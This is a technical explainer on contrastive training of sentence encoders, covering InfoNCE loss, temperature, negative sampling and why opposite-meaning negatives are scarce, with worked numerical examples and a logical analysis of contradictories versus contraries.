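# Contrastive learning of sentence embeddings and the shortage of opposite-meaning examples

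## What is a sentence embedding, and what are positive and negative pairs?

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning. A program called a sentence encoder produces it, and this is now almost always a type of neural network called a transformer. Sentences with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. Encoders learn to produce such embeddings mostly through contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of same-meaning sentences together and those of other sentences apart. This training needs examples of both kinds. Same-meaning examples are easy to make in bulk, but sentences that reverse a given meaning are hard to obtain.

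Mathematically, the list is a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys open encoders whose vectors contain from 312 to 4,096 numbers.

### From tokens to one vector

Many sentence encoders start from BERT, a Google model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special token named CLS (for "classification") at the front. Each token then gets a starting vector, which is the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position and one for which of two input texts it belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT, these vectors hold 768 numbers and pass through 12 layers. Each layer uses self-attention to update every token's vector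 with information from all the other tokens, on the left and on the right. By the last layer, the vector for "plan" in "The committee approved the plan" also contains information about "committee" and "approved".

The output is still one vector per token, but a sentence embedding has to be a single vector. Combining the token vectors into one is called pooling, which Zhang and colleagues write as a weighted sum. CLS pooling gives the first token a weight of 1 and every other token 0. Mean pooling averages the vectors by giving each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n. Encoders made from GPT-style language models usually take the last token's vector, because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one has access to the whole text.

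Averaging can in principle lose a lot of information, because two texts may have the same mean even if their token vectors are scattered differently. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this loss on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high value means that the averages nearly coincide although the scatter differs. Plain BERT scored 0.396 on average over pairs of Wikipedia texts, while three contrastively trained encoders derived from it scored between 0.018 and 0.193. One small encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, got worse with training, going from 0.242 to 0.313. Because the texts were paired at random, these results are only weak evidence about two sentences that differ in a single word.

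Training matters far more than the choice of pooling. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared vectors from an untuned BERT with human judgments of similarity, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Mean pooling scored 54.81 and the CLS vector 29.19, both below the 61.32 from averaging GloVe vectors, an older technique that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The low CLS score is consistent with a footnote in which Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training. After training on labelled sentence pairs, the same network reached 74.89. In *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), a contrastive method that later work often builds on, the choice of pooling made almost no difference after training with labelled pairs, with scores of 86.2 for CLS and 86.1 for averaging.

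### Cosine similarity and its uses

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each has length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25, or 0.96, and the angle is about 16 degrees. If v is (4, −3) instead, the dot product and the cosine are both 0, and the vectors are at a right angle. If v is (−3, −4), the cosine is −1. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. Where an encoder puts a sentence and its opposite depends on how it was trained, so a cosine of −1 does not necessarily mean that two sentences have opposite meanings.

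Sentence embeddings are appealing because they make comparisons fast. BERT on its own can judge the similarity of two sentences by processing them together, an arrangement called a cross-encoder. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes 49,995,000 runs of the network, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. With embeddings, the network runs only once per sentence, which took about 5 seconds for all 10,000, and computing the cosines took another hundredth of a second. Embeddings also cut the time needed to find a duplicate of a new question among the 40 million on Quora from over 50 hours to a few milliseconds.

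Search returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's, and many chatbots use this kind of search to fetch passages before they answer. Clustering groups neighbouring vectors. Current encoders also handle media other than text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) describes a Google model, trained by large-scale contrastive learning, that places video, audio, images and text in one space. Dua and Schechter Vera (2026) present a lightweight open one in *EmbeddingGemma 2*.

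The encoder is fast because it processes each sentence alone, but this also prevents it from comparing two sentences word by word. Reimers and Gurevych saw the effect with arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. On a topic absent from training, the cross-encoder scored 57.23 and the embeddings 50.65. One would expect this limit to matter more for opposites, because the word "rejected" has to change the sentence's vector enough to show up in the cosine, and the encoder must produce that vector without access to the other sentence.

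### Four sentences and the kinds of pairs

The anchor is the sentence that the others are compared with during training. In this example, it is "The committee approved the plan". The table compares it with three other sentences, using a score that measures only word overlap. Each sentence is represented by a vector with a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for every other word, and the score is the cosine between the anchor's vector and the other sentence's vector.

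| Sentence | Relation to the anchor | Shared-word cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The panel gave the proposal its consent | paraphrase | 0.20 |
| The committee rejected the plan | opposite | 0.75 |
| Whales breathe air | unrelated | 0.00 |

The paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the anchor, while the opposite changes only the verb. Judging meaning by lexical overlap, the share of words that two sentences have in common, would therefore wrongly rank the opposite as closer to the anchor than the paraphrase.

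A positive is a sentence that training treats as having the same meaning as the anchor. The panel sentence is a natural choice, but a positive need not be a paraphrase. In one set of Wikipedia data that Reimers and Gurevych used, the positive was another sentence from the same article section. For example, a sentence about Alice Arnold joining the BBC's radio drama company in 1988 was paired with one about media attention in 2012. In the label-free version of SimCSE, the positive is the anchor itself, encoded a second time with random noise inside the network.

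A negative is a sentence that training pushes away from the anchor. "Whales breathe air" is a random negative, used only because it happens to be in the same batch as the anchor. A batch is the group of examples that the network processes in one training step. If the panel sentence also happens to be in the batch as part of another example, it is a false negative, because training pushes it away from the anchor even though the two mean the same thing.

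A hard negative is a negative that the encoder places close to the anchor. An opposite is a sentence about the same matter that cannot be true together with the anchor. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The committee published the plan" are both very likely hard negatives because their wording is close to the anchor's, but only the first is an opposite. A sentence can also be an opposite without being a hard negative, since whether it contradicts the anchor depends on its meaning and not on where the encoder places it.

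The distinction is easy to miss because the term "hard negative" is so common in the training of search systems. For instance, the encoders in *ModernELECTRA* (2026) learn from batches of 1,024 triplets, each containing a query, a passage that answers it and a mined hard negative. "Mined" means that software selected the passage because it looks relevant to the query but is not marked as an answer. Such a passage is typically on the right topic but unhelpful, and there is no particular reason to expect it to contradict anything.

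### How STS and NLI work

Researchers usually grade sentence encoders on semantic textual similarity, or STS. People rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning). For the English data of the 2017 round, *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) averaged five ratings per pair. The encoder's grade is the Spearman rank correlation between these ratings and its cosines, which measures how well the order of the pairs by rating agrees with their order by cosine. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed, and papers tend to multiply it by 100. Only the order counts, so an encoder is not penalized if its cosines all fall between 0.6 and 0.9. Cer and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow the ratings in a straight line. Reimers and Gurevych argued that Pearson suits STS badly, and Gao and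 colleagues followed them in using Spearman.

A toy case shows what the grade can hide. Suppose raters give the anchor and its paraphrase a 5, the anchor and its opposite a 2, and the anchor and the whales a 0. With no ties, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The shared-word score swaps the paraphrase and the opposite, so two pairs are off by one rank each, and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A bare word count thus earns a respectable 0.5 while making the one mistake that matters here. Something similar happened in the real competition. Cer and colleagues used this same shared-word cosine as their baseline (after machine translation, where the languages differed), and it reached a Pearson correlation of 53.7, which would have placed it 23rd among 44 systems.

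The 2 for the opposite is a guess based on the examples in the rating guide. The guide's example of a 2 is "They flew out of the nest in groups" paired with "They flew into the nest together", while a woman playing the violin and a young lady listening to the guitar get a 1. Raters therefore give credit for a shared scene even when the direction of events is reversed, and STS never requires an encoder to rank opposites last.

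Encoders don't yet reliably keep paraphrases together either. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) uses a language model to reword, lengthen, shorten or translate the texts in existing tests. Human raters judged that the altered texts mostly kept their meaning. Across 11 encoders, the average score on English data fell by 8.4 points, or by 4.6 without translation, which is an unfair test for encoders built for English. Larger models scored higher overall, but their scores still fell by around five points in most cases.

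Natural language inference, or NLI, is a different task that supplies much of the training data. It presents a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the job is to choose one of three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define them crisply:

- Entailment: the hypothesis is necessarily true whenever the premise is true.
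- Contradiction: the hypothesis is necessarily false whenever the premise is true.
- Neutral: neither condition holds.

With the committee's approval as the premise, the panel sentence is an entailment, the rejection a contradiction and the whales neutral.

Entailment only has to hold in one direction, so it is looser than paraphrase. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowdworkers photo captions and asked them to write one sentence for each label. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, though a reader couldn't tell from that sentence that the animals are dogs.

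Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on whether we assume they refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" conflict only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying both sentences to the same photo. For the committee sentences, we similarly have to assume that both report the same decision on the same plan.

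Together the two corpora hold about a million pairs, and roughly a third are contradictions that people wrote. So they are the obvious first place to look for opposites, although the example contradiction for the caption about running dogs, "The pets are sitting on a couch", shares almost no words with it.

### Why the useful negatives are the scarce ones

Random negatives take no extra work to collect, and a large batch supplies thousands of them for every anchor. But they are usually easy to distinguish from the anchor. An encoder can separate "The committee approved the plan" from "Whales breathe air" using only the difference between committees and whales, regardless of how it represents the verb.

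Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* that contrastive training should favour words that reveal a sentence's topic. A positive tends to contain words that often occur with the anchor's words, whereas a random negative contains words from anywhere, so an encoder can tell the two apart largely by topic. In their measurements on BERT's CLS vector, how informative a word is about its sentence's topic explained none of the variation in that word's influence on the embedding. After SimCSE training without labels, it explained 32 per cent. With mean pooling, the figure was already 24 per cent for BERT and was 23 per cent for Sentence-BERT, so the increase is not universal. "Approved" and "rejected" presumably occur with much the same words. If so, swapping one for the other changes little of what random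 negatives train an encoder to detect.

The encoder could learn this from seeing the anchor next to "The committee rejected the plan". But a sentence about the same committee and plan with the opposite verdict is very unlikely to be in the batch by chance, even in batches of 32,768, the size Zhang and colleagues report for an encoder named E5. The most instructive negatives are therefore the hardest to get, because somebody has to find or write one for each anchor and check that it really conflicts with the anchor.

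## How does the contrastive loss pull some pairs together and push others apart?

In contrastive training, the encoder has to make each anchor more similar to its positive than to the other candidates in a set. The loss is small when the positive's similarity is clearly the highest and large when it isn't, and each training step adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. Most sentence encoders use a loss from 2018 called InfoNCE. It is still used with networks much larger than BERT. For example, *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) uses it in a method for turning large language models into encoders.

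### InfoNCE with in-batch negatives

A batch contains N pairs, each made up of an anchor and its positive. The training program encodes all the sentences and compares every anchor with all N positives. One of them is the anchor's own, and the other N − 1 serve as its negatives. A batch of 64 pairs therefore gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons with negatives. The loss for one anchor is

L = −log( exp(s₊/τ) / Z ), where Z = exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

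- s₊ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its positive.
- sₖ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and negative number k, and Σₖ adds up the terms for all N − 1 negatives.
- τ (tau) is the temperature, a positive number that the developers usually fix before training, often at 0.05.
- exp(x) is e to the power x, with e about 2.718, and log is the natural logarithm.

Dividing each exponential by the total Z, an operation called softmax, turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The positive's share is p₊, and the share of negative k is pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ)/Z. The loss for each anchor is −log p₊, which is close to 0 when p₊ is near 1. If all 64 candidates score the same, p₊ is 1/64 and the loss is log 64, or about 4.16. The loss for the batch is the average over its anchors.

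The set of negatives varies slightly between papers. *ConSERT* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021) encodes every sentence twice and uses both versions of all the others, which gives each anchor 2(N − 1) negatives. When Gao and colleagues add one hard negative per anchor, they include all N of them in every anchor's sum, so a sentence written to contradict one anchor is also a random negative for the rest of the batch.

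The cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors because otherwise a network could make the shares arbitrarily lopsided just by lengthening all its vectors, as Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. In practice the difference may be slight. SimCSE scored 85.9 on the development part of an STS test with plain dot products, against 86.2 with cosines.

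### How hard each sentence is pushed or pulled

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one similarity changes. It is easier to find if we first write the loss as

L = −s₊/τ + log Z

Only one term of Z contains sₖ, so differentiating with respect to sₖ gives

∂L/∂sₖ = (1/Z) · exp(sₖ/τ)/τ = pₖ/τ

For the positive there is an extra −1/τ from the first part of the loss:

∂L/∂s₊ = −1/τ + p₊/τ = −(1 − p₊)/τ

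Gradient descent lowers each negative's similarity with a force equal to that negative's softmax share divided by the temperature, and it raises the positive's similarity in proportion to 1 minus the positive's share. Because the shares add up to 1, the pushes on all the negatives add up to exactly the pull on the positive, as Wang and Liu (2020) note in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. If no negative has a noticeable share, the positive gets almost no pull either.

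*Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and Nie, 2024) does the same calculation for the anchor's vector. If h₊ is the positive's vector and hₖ is a negative's, both scaled to length 1, the gradient is Σₖ (pₖ/τ)(hₖ − h₊). Each negative thus moves the anchor in the direction from that negative to the positive. For the whale sentence, this direction is mostly the difference in topic. For "The committee rejected the plan", the parts of the vectors that encode the committee and the plan should largely cancel, leaving whatever the encoder encodes about approving and rejecting. So an opposite changes what the encoder learns as well as how strongly it learns. This is a bit idealized, because training changes weights that all sentences share and so can't move one vector by itself.

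### One opposite against 63 random negatives

Take a batch of 64 with τ = 0.05. The positive has a similarity of 1.0 and the 63 random negatives have 0.30. Dividing by the temperature gives 20 and 6, and so

exp(20) ≈ 485,165,000 and 63 × exp(6) ≈ 25,400

The negatives' terms add up to about 0.00005 times the positive's term, so the loss is also about 0.00005. The pull on the positive is 0.001. The encoder already separates the positive from these negatives, and training on more batches like this one would barely change it.

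Now add one negated sentence at 0.93. (Both 0.93 and 0.30 are typical scores that Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SNCSE*, measured for SimCSE.) Its term is exp(18.6), or about 119,640,000, so

L = log( (485,165,000 + 119,640,000 + 25,400) / 485,165,000 ) ≈ 0.22

The loss is over 4,000 times as large as before. The negated sentence gets 19.8 per cent of the softmax probability, while the 63 random negatives share 0.004 per cent. The push on the negated sentence is 0.198/0.05, or about 4.0, and the pull on the positive rises to about the same size.

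Making up for a missing opposite with a bigger batch would take about 297,000 random negatives at 0.30, because the negated sentence's term is exp((0.93 − 0.30)/0.05) = exp(12.6) times as large as a random negative's. The batch size reported for E5 gives 32,767 random negatives, and with those the loss is 0.027, about an eighth of what the opposite produces. This fits with what Gao and colleagues found when they tried batches of 64 to 512. The size hardly mattered once they had tuned the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, though they attribute this to starting from a pre-trained network.

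The example exaggerates how useless random negatives are. Their scores vary, with 0.30 the most common, and the exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight. One random negative scoring 0.60 would contribute more than six times as much as all 63 at 0.30 combined. Such sentences probably share a topic or some wording with the anchor, so the encoder still learns something from them, though it would learn about reversed meaning only by luck.

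A positive at 1.0 is also the easiest possible case, since the positive here is the anchor itself. If the positive is instead a real paraphrase scoring 0.85, below the opposite's 0.93, the loss rises to 1.78 and the opposite takes 83 per cent of the softmax. InfoNCE therefore corrects a wrong ranking strongly if the opposite is in the batch.

### What the temperature changes

The table repeats the calculation at four temperatures. The last column gives the opposite's part of the total push on all 64 negatives.

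| Temperature | Loss with 63 random negatives | Loss after adding the opposite | Opposite's softmax share | Opposite's part of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.0009 | 0.09% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.22 | 19.8% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.44 | 32.0% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 3.47 | 3.50 | 2.8% | 2.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the opposite-meaning sentence gets less than twice the push of a random negative, so its effect is small next to that of all the random negatives combined. The loss also can't get near 0, because cosines only run from −1 to 1. Even with the positive at 1 and every negative at −1, the loss would be 2.25. Training would keep pushing sentences about whales away from sentences about committees long after the encoder could tell them apart.

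Lowering the temperature concentrates the push on the closest negative, but it also ends the push sooner. At 0.01 the opposite receives practically all of the push, but the force is only 0.09, compared with about 4.0 at 0.05, because the positive's lead of 0.07 is seven times the lower temperature and only 1.4 times the higher one. Li and colleagues separate these two effects into two factors. They call the first, 1 − p₊, "gradient dissipation", and in their simulations it drops quickly to 0 once the negatives are far enough from the anchor. The second divides the remaining push among the negatives. In trained encoders, a temperature of 0.05 is enough for the hardest negative to dominate.

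Li and colleagues found that the fading push helps on STS. They built a version of the loss with a cut-off, which stops the push once the positive leads the closest negative by 0.3. Raising the cut-off towards 1 kept the push going for longer and lowered the score. Their explanation is that STS ratings are graded, and an encoder that forces positives and negatives very far apart may lose the grades in between. So there is a good reason to stop pushing easy negatives away, even though it means that a batch without opposites soon has little effect on the encoder.

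Gao and colleagues trained SimCSE at several temperatures. On the same STS development data, it scored 84.9 at 0.001, 85.4 at 0.01, 86.2 at 0.05, 82.0 at 0.1 and 64.0 at 1. Lowering the temperature from 0.05 to 0.001 reduced the score by only 1.3 points, while raising it to 0.1 reduced the score by 4.2.

Wang and Liu derived the loss at both extremes of τ and tested each version on images. As τ grows without limit, the loss pushes all negatives away equally, and the resulting encoders did clearly worse than ordinary ones. They became competitive again when training explicitly selected the hardest negatives, so the benefit seems to come from focusing on close negatives rather than from the exponential itself. As τ approaches 0, only the closest negative counts, and only if it scores above the positive. The network learned nothing useful with this version.

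Concentrating on close negatives carries a risk that Wang and Liu call the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. An anchor's nearest neighbours are the sentences or images most likely to share its meaning, so a low temperature also pushes false negatives away hardest. Because the formula uses only similarities, a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.93 that landed among the negatives by accident would get exactly the same 19.8 per cent share as the negated sentence.

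### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola describe what the loss does to the whole space with two measures. Let f(x) be the embedding of sentence x, scaled to length 1, and let E stand for an average. In the form that Gao and colleagues use, the measures are

alignment = E ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖², averaged over pairs of an anchor x and its positive x⁺

uniformity = log E exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), averaged over random pairs of sentences x and y

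Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. Alignment is 0 if every positive has the same embedding as its anchor. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings cover the sphere of vectors of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos, so uniformity would be −0.8 if every random pair had a cosine of 0.8, and −4 if every pair were at a right angle. An encoder has to do well on both measures, since one that gave every sentence the same vector would have perfect alignment but the worst possible uniformity, 0.

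The connection with InfoNCE appears when there are many negatives. Wang and Isola prove that, as their number M goes to infinity, the average loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[ log E exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ]

where x⁻ is a random sentence and the inner average runs over x⁻. The first term is lowest when alignment is perfect. The second is lowest when the embeddings are spread perfectly evenly, if any encoder can achieve that. The gap between the actual loss and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many negatives.

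To test the idea, Wang and Isola trained hundreds of encoders with different mixtures of the losses, and those with low values for both alignment and uniformity performed best. Training on these two measures alone worked slightly better than InfoNCE on one set of images, with an accuracy of 81.15 per cent against 80.46, but worse on text. The sentence encoders learned from neighbouring sentences in books and then had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The best encoder trained only with InfoNCE reached 77.51 per cent on film reviews and 83.86 on product reviews, while the best one trained only on the two measures reached 73.76 and 80.95. For sentences, then, alignment and uniformity describe the loss well but cannot fully replace it.

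The positions of an anchor's opposites have little effect on either average. The alignment term includes only positives, and the other term averages over random sentences, few of which are opposites of the anchor.

Wang and Liu give an example in which two items swap places on the sphere, along with their positives, and the loss stays the same. For sentences, this means that the loss does not directly favour a space where the approval's nearest neighbour is a paraphrase over one where it is the rejection, as long as the paraphrase isn't the anchor's own positive. In practice, the pre-trained network and what the positives have in common determine the order of the neighbours, and both could easily favour shared words.

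### Spreading out the narrow cone

Pre-trained networks start with their vectors bunched together. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine between random words in BERT, GPT-2 and an older network, ELMo. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. The vectors occupy a narrow cone, an uneven spread of directions that researchers call anisotropy.

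The problem carries over to sentence vectors. Yan and colleagues found that BERT gave almost all pairs in an STS test a cosine between 0.6 and 1.0, including pairs that human raters considered completely unrelated. Contrastive training on unlabelled sentences from the STS datasets spread the cosines out and raised BERT's average STS result from 53.86 to 72.74.

Random negatives contribute a good deal to the loss early in training, while the space is crowded, mostly by spreading the embeddings apart. If the 63 negatives from the earlier example have a similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.30, and there is no opposite, the loss is 0.77 and the positive gets less than half of the softmax probability. As training pushes the negatives down to 0.50, the loss falls to 0.003, and at 0.30 it reaches the earlier value of 0.00005.

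Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the spreading. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the second term of the limit above is at least as large as the average dot product over all pairs, divided by τ. The average dot product equals ‖μ‖², the squared length of the mean embedding μ. Reducing the second term therefore lowers an upper bound on the length of μ. Embeddings in a cone have a long mean vector, because vectors that point in similar directions don't cancel when averaged.

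Sentence embeddings can stay bunched together even after contrastive training. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated the mean embedding μ from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for a range of current encoders. Its length was 0.85 for e5-large-instruct and 0.19 for the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Squaring these lengths gives the average cosine between two random sentences, about 0.72 and 0.04 respectively. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in a Llama language model, contrastive training without labels reduced the bunching of word vectors, but training with labels increased it.

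The remaining bunching may not do much harm. Removing the component along μ from every embedding improved e5-large-instruct by only 0.62 percentage points on a broad set of tasks. Whitening, a stronger correction that equalizes the spread in all directions, lowered its score by 5.18 points and hurt all five encoders that Ren and colleagues tested. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) similarly concludes that the best degree of evenness may depend on the task.

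Researchers still disagree about what causes the cone. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) lists rare words and details of the training setup among the proposed causes, and argues that the geometry of syntax may contribute. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reviews evidence that a language model's token embeddings are spread almost evenly around their own centre, which has drifted away from the origin. It traces the drift to Adam, the algorithm that most training runs use to update the weights. If this is right, the cone is mainly an offset shared by all the embeddings, and its name is slightly misleading.

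### An opposite only has to score below the positive

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the positive's term gives another way of writing the loss:

L = log( 1 + Σₖ exp((sₖ − s₊)/τ) )

The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 0.2 to all of them would not change it. It has no target similarity, such as 0 for unrelated sentences or −1 for opposites.

Hugging Face's documentation page *e5 small v2* attributes the E5 encoders' cosines of around 0.7 to 1.0 to a temperature of 0.01, and says that their relative order is what matters. If a positive scores 0.90 and all the negatives score 0.75, the gap is 15 times the temperature, and the loss is only 0.01 even with 32,767 negatives. An encoder can therefore reach a very low loss in training without ever giving two sentences a low score. In the discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, an E5 developer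 adds that the low temperature improved rankings in preliminary experiments.

Wang and Liu found that low temperatures spread embeddings more evenly, which may seem inconsistent with this. The results probably differ because E5 started from a pre-trained network whose vectors were already bunched together. At a low temperature, a small difference in similarity between matching and non-matching pairs is enough to make the loss small, so training can stop pushing vectors apart while they are still bunched.

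In a thread titled *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a user asks how training could leave unrelated sentences with a score of 0.79 when it "should have been 0". The reply is that contrastive scores serve to rank relevant and irrelevant texts.

The loss from the negated sentence nearly vanishes long before its cosine turns negative. With the positive still at 1.0 and τ at 0.05, moving the negated sentence from 0.93 to 0.75 cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.007, and the push falls to about a thirtieth of its earlier strength. Moving it from 0.75 to −1 could reduce the loss by only another 0.007. An encoder trained on plenty of opposites could therefore learn to rank them reliably below paraphrases and still give them cosines that most people would read as "very similar".

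### Comparison with a triplet loss

An older alternative, the triplet loss, works with one anchor, one positive and one negative at a time. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), a review, cites Sentence-BERT as an encoder trained this way. Written with cosines, the loss is

L = max(0, s₋ − s₊ + m)

where s₋ is the negative's similarity and m is the margin, the lead that the positive should have. With a margin of 0.3 and the positive at 1.0, a random negative at 0.30 gives a loss of exactly 0. The opposite at 0.93 gives 0.23, and training pushes on it until it falls to 0.70.

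The triplet loss pushes an opposite away with a constant strength of 1 until the margin is reached, then stops. Over the same range, InfoNCE's push fades from about 4.0 at a similarity of 0.93 to 0.05 at 0.70. The margin directly sets how much closer the positive must be than the negative, whereas the temperature sets this indirectly by controlling how fast the push fades. InfoNCE also finds the hardest negatives in the batch automatically, while a triplet loss needs a separate step to select them. In the versions that Li and colleagues analysed, the program selects the closest negative in the batch for each anchor. This makes the triplet loss similar to InfoNCE at a low temperature, which applies most of its push to that same sentence. Both kinds of loss give competitive results on STS.

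## What counts as the opposite of a sentence?

Training an encoder on opposites requires deciding which sentences count as opposites. "The committee did not approve the plan" and "The committee rejected the plan" both conflict with "The committee approved the plan", but in different ways. Papers on encoders tend to give both the same label, such as "negation" or "contradiction", and sometimes also apply it to edited sentences that don't conflict with the original.

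### Contradictories and contraries

Two sentences are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The distinction goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contradiction* (2006) gives "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" as contradictories, and "He is happy" and "He is sad" as contraries. For the committee, the difference shows up when a vote doesn't take place:

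| Sentence | Committee votes yes | Committee votes no | Committee postpones the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the plan | true | false | false |
| The committee did not approve the plan | false | true | true |
| The committee rejected the plan | false | true | false |
| The committee did not reject the plan | true | false | true |

"Did not approve" is the contradictory of the first sentence because the two have opposite truth values in every column. "Rejected" is a contrary because both it and "approved" are false after a postponement. The contrary is the stronger claim, since rejecting the plan implies not approving it, but a committee that did not approve the plan may still do so later. The sentence in the last row is compatible with approval but does not imply it, so adding "not" to an antonym doesn't restore the original meaning.

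Both kinds count as opposites and get the contradiction label in NLI, so an NLI corpus doesn't record which kind a pair is.

As in the example of the sunken boat, two sentences conflict only if they refer to the same thing. Unclear reference led to inconsistent labels in SICK, a collection of about 10,000 English sentence pairs that Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) introduced in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. Crowdworkers labelled each pair in both directions, without knowing that the sentences came from captions. Contradiction ought to be symmetric, but Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Textual Inference*, found 603 pairs labelled as a contradiction in one direction and neutral in the other. In eight more, the first sentence was labelled as entailing the second, and the second as contradicting the first. They examined 108 of these 611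 pairs and traced 81 to unclear reference. For instance, a woman in a crowd who is carrying a black bag and one who isn't may be two different women.

### Edits that may not produce an opposite

Replacing a word with its antonym usually gives a contrary, because most antonyms have something in between. But the two sentences may not conflict at all, depending on which word changes. "The committee approved the long-term plan" and "The committee approved the short-term plan" are both true if the committee approved both plans.

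Changed numbers are even less predictable. If "Seven members voted for the plan" is a full count, "Five members voted for the plan" conflicts with it. But if the second sentence means "at least five", it follows from the first. Whether changing a name creates a conflict depends on whether more than one person or group can fill the role. The finance committee and the transport committee can both approve a plan, but "Ortiz cast the deciding vote" and "Chen cast the deciding vote" conflict if they describe the same vote. Swapping two names within a sentence also often produces a compatible sentence, since the committee can thank the mayor and the mayor can thank the committee.

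Weakening an obligation changes a sentence's meaning without producing its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia arranges words for obligation and permission in the same pattern as other opposites. Under that pattern, "The committee needn't approve the plan" is the contradictory of "The committee must approve the plan", and "The committee can't approve the plan" is a contrary. "The committee should approve the plan" is neither. A committee that must approve a plan presumably also should, so the weaker sentence is compatible with the stronger one and arguably follows from it. Replacing "must" with "should" still matters a great deal in a contract or a safety rule, because it turns a requirement into advice. An encoder should register the change, but labeling it a contradiction in a training set would be wrong.

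An unrelated sentence such as "Whales breathe air" isn't an opposite either, since it can be true whatever the committee decides.

### Where the negation applies

"Every member approved the plan" has two obvious opposites. "Not every member approved the plan" is its contradictory, and "No member approved the plan" is a contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* sets out this pattern for all sentences of this form. If each member of a nine-person committee either approves or doesn't, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes. "Every member approved" is true in one of them, and "Not every member approved" is true in the other 511. "No member approved" is true in only one of those 511. If seven members approve, "Every member approved" and "No member approved" are both false. A program that only inserts "not" produces "Every member did not approve the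 plan", which an English speaker can read as either opposite.

Joined claims behave similarly. The negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B":

¬(A ∧ B) = ¬A ∨ ¬B

The contradictory of "The committee approved the plan and published the budget" is "The committee did not approve the plan or did not publish the budget". It is true in three situations: only the approval failed, only the publication failed, or both did. A sentence describing just one of these situations is a contrary. With n independent claims there are 2ⁿ − 1 such situations, so a sentence with five independent claims can be false in 31 ways.

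*SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) gives an example pair from SICK in which the second sentence negates both halves of the first. The first sentence has boys playing outdoors and a man smiling nearby, and the second is "There is no boy playing outdoors and there is no man smiling". If the boys were playing and the man was frowning, both sentences would be false.

Editing a subordinate clause may not change a sentence's main claim. "The committee approved the plan, although the mayor opposed it" conflicts with the version in which the mayor supported it, but the committee approved the plan in both. An edit inside a conditional may not create a conflict at all. "If the committee approves the plan, the mayor will resign" and "If the committee rejects the plan, the mayor will resign" are both true if the mayor will resign either way.

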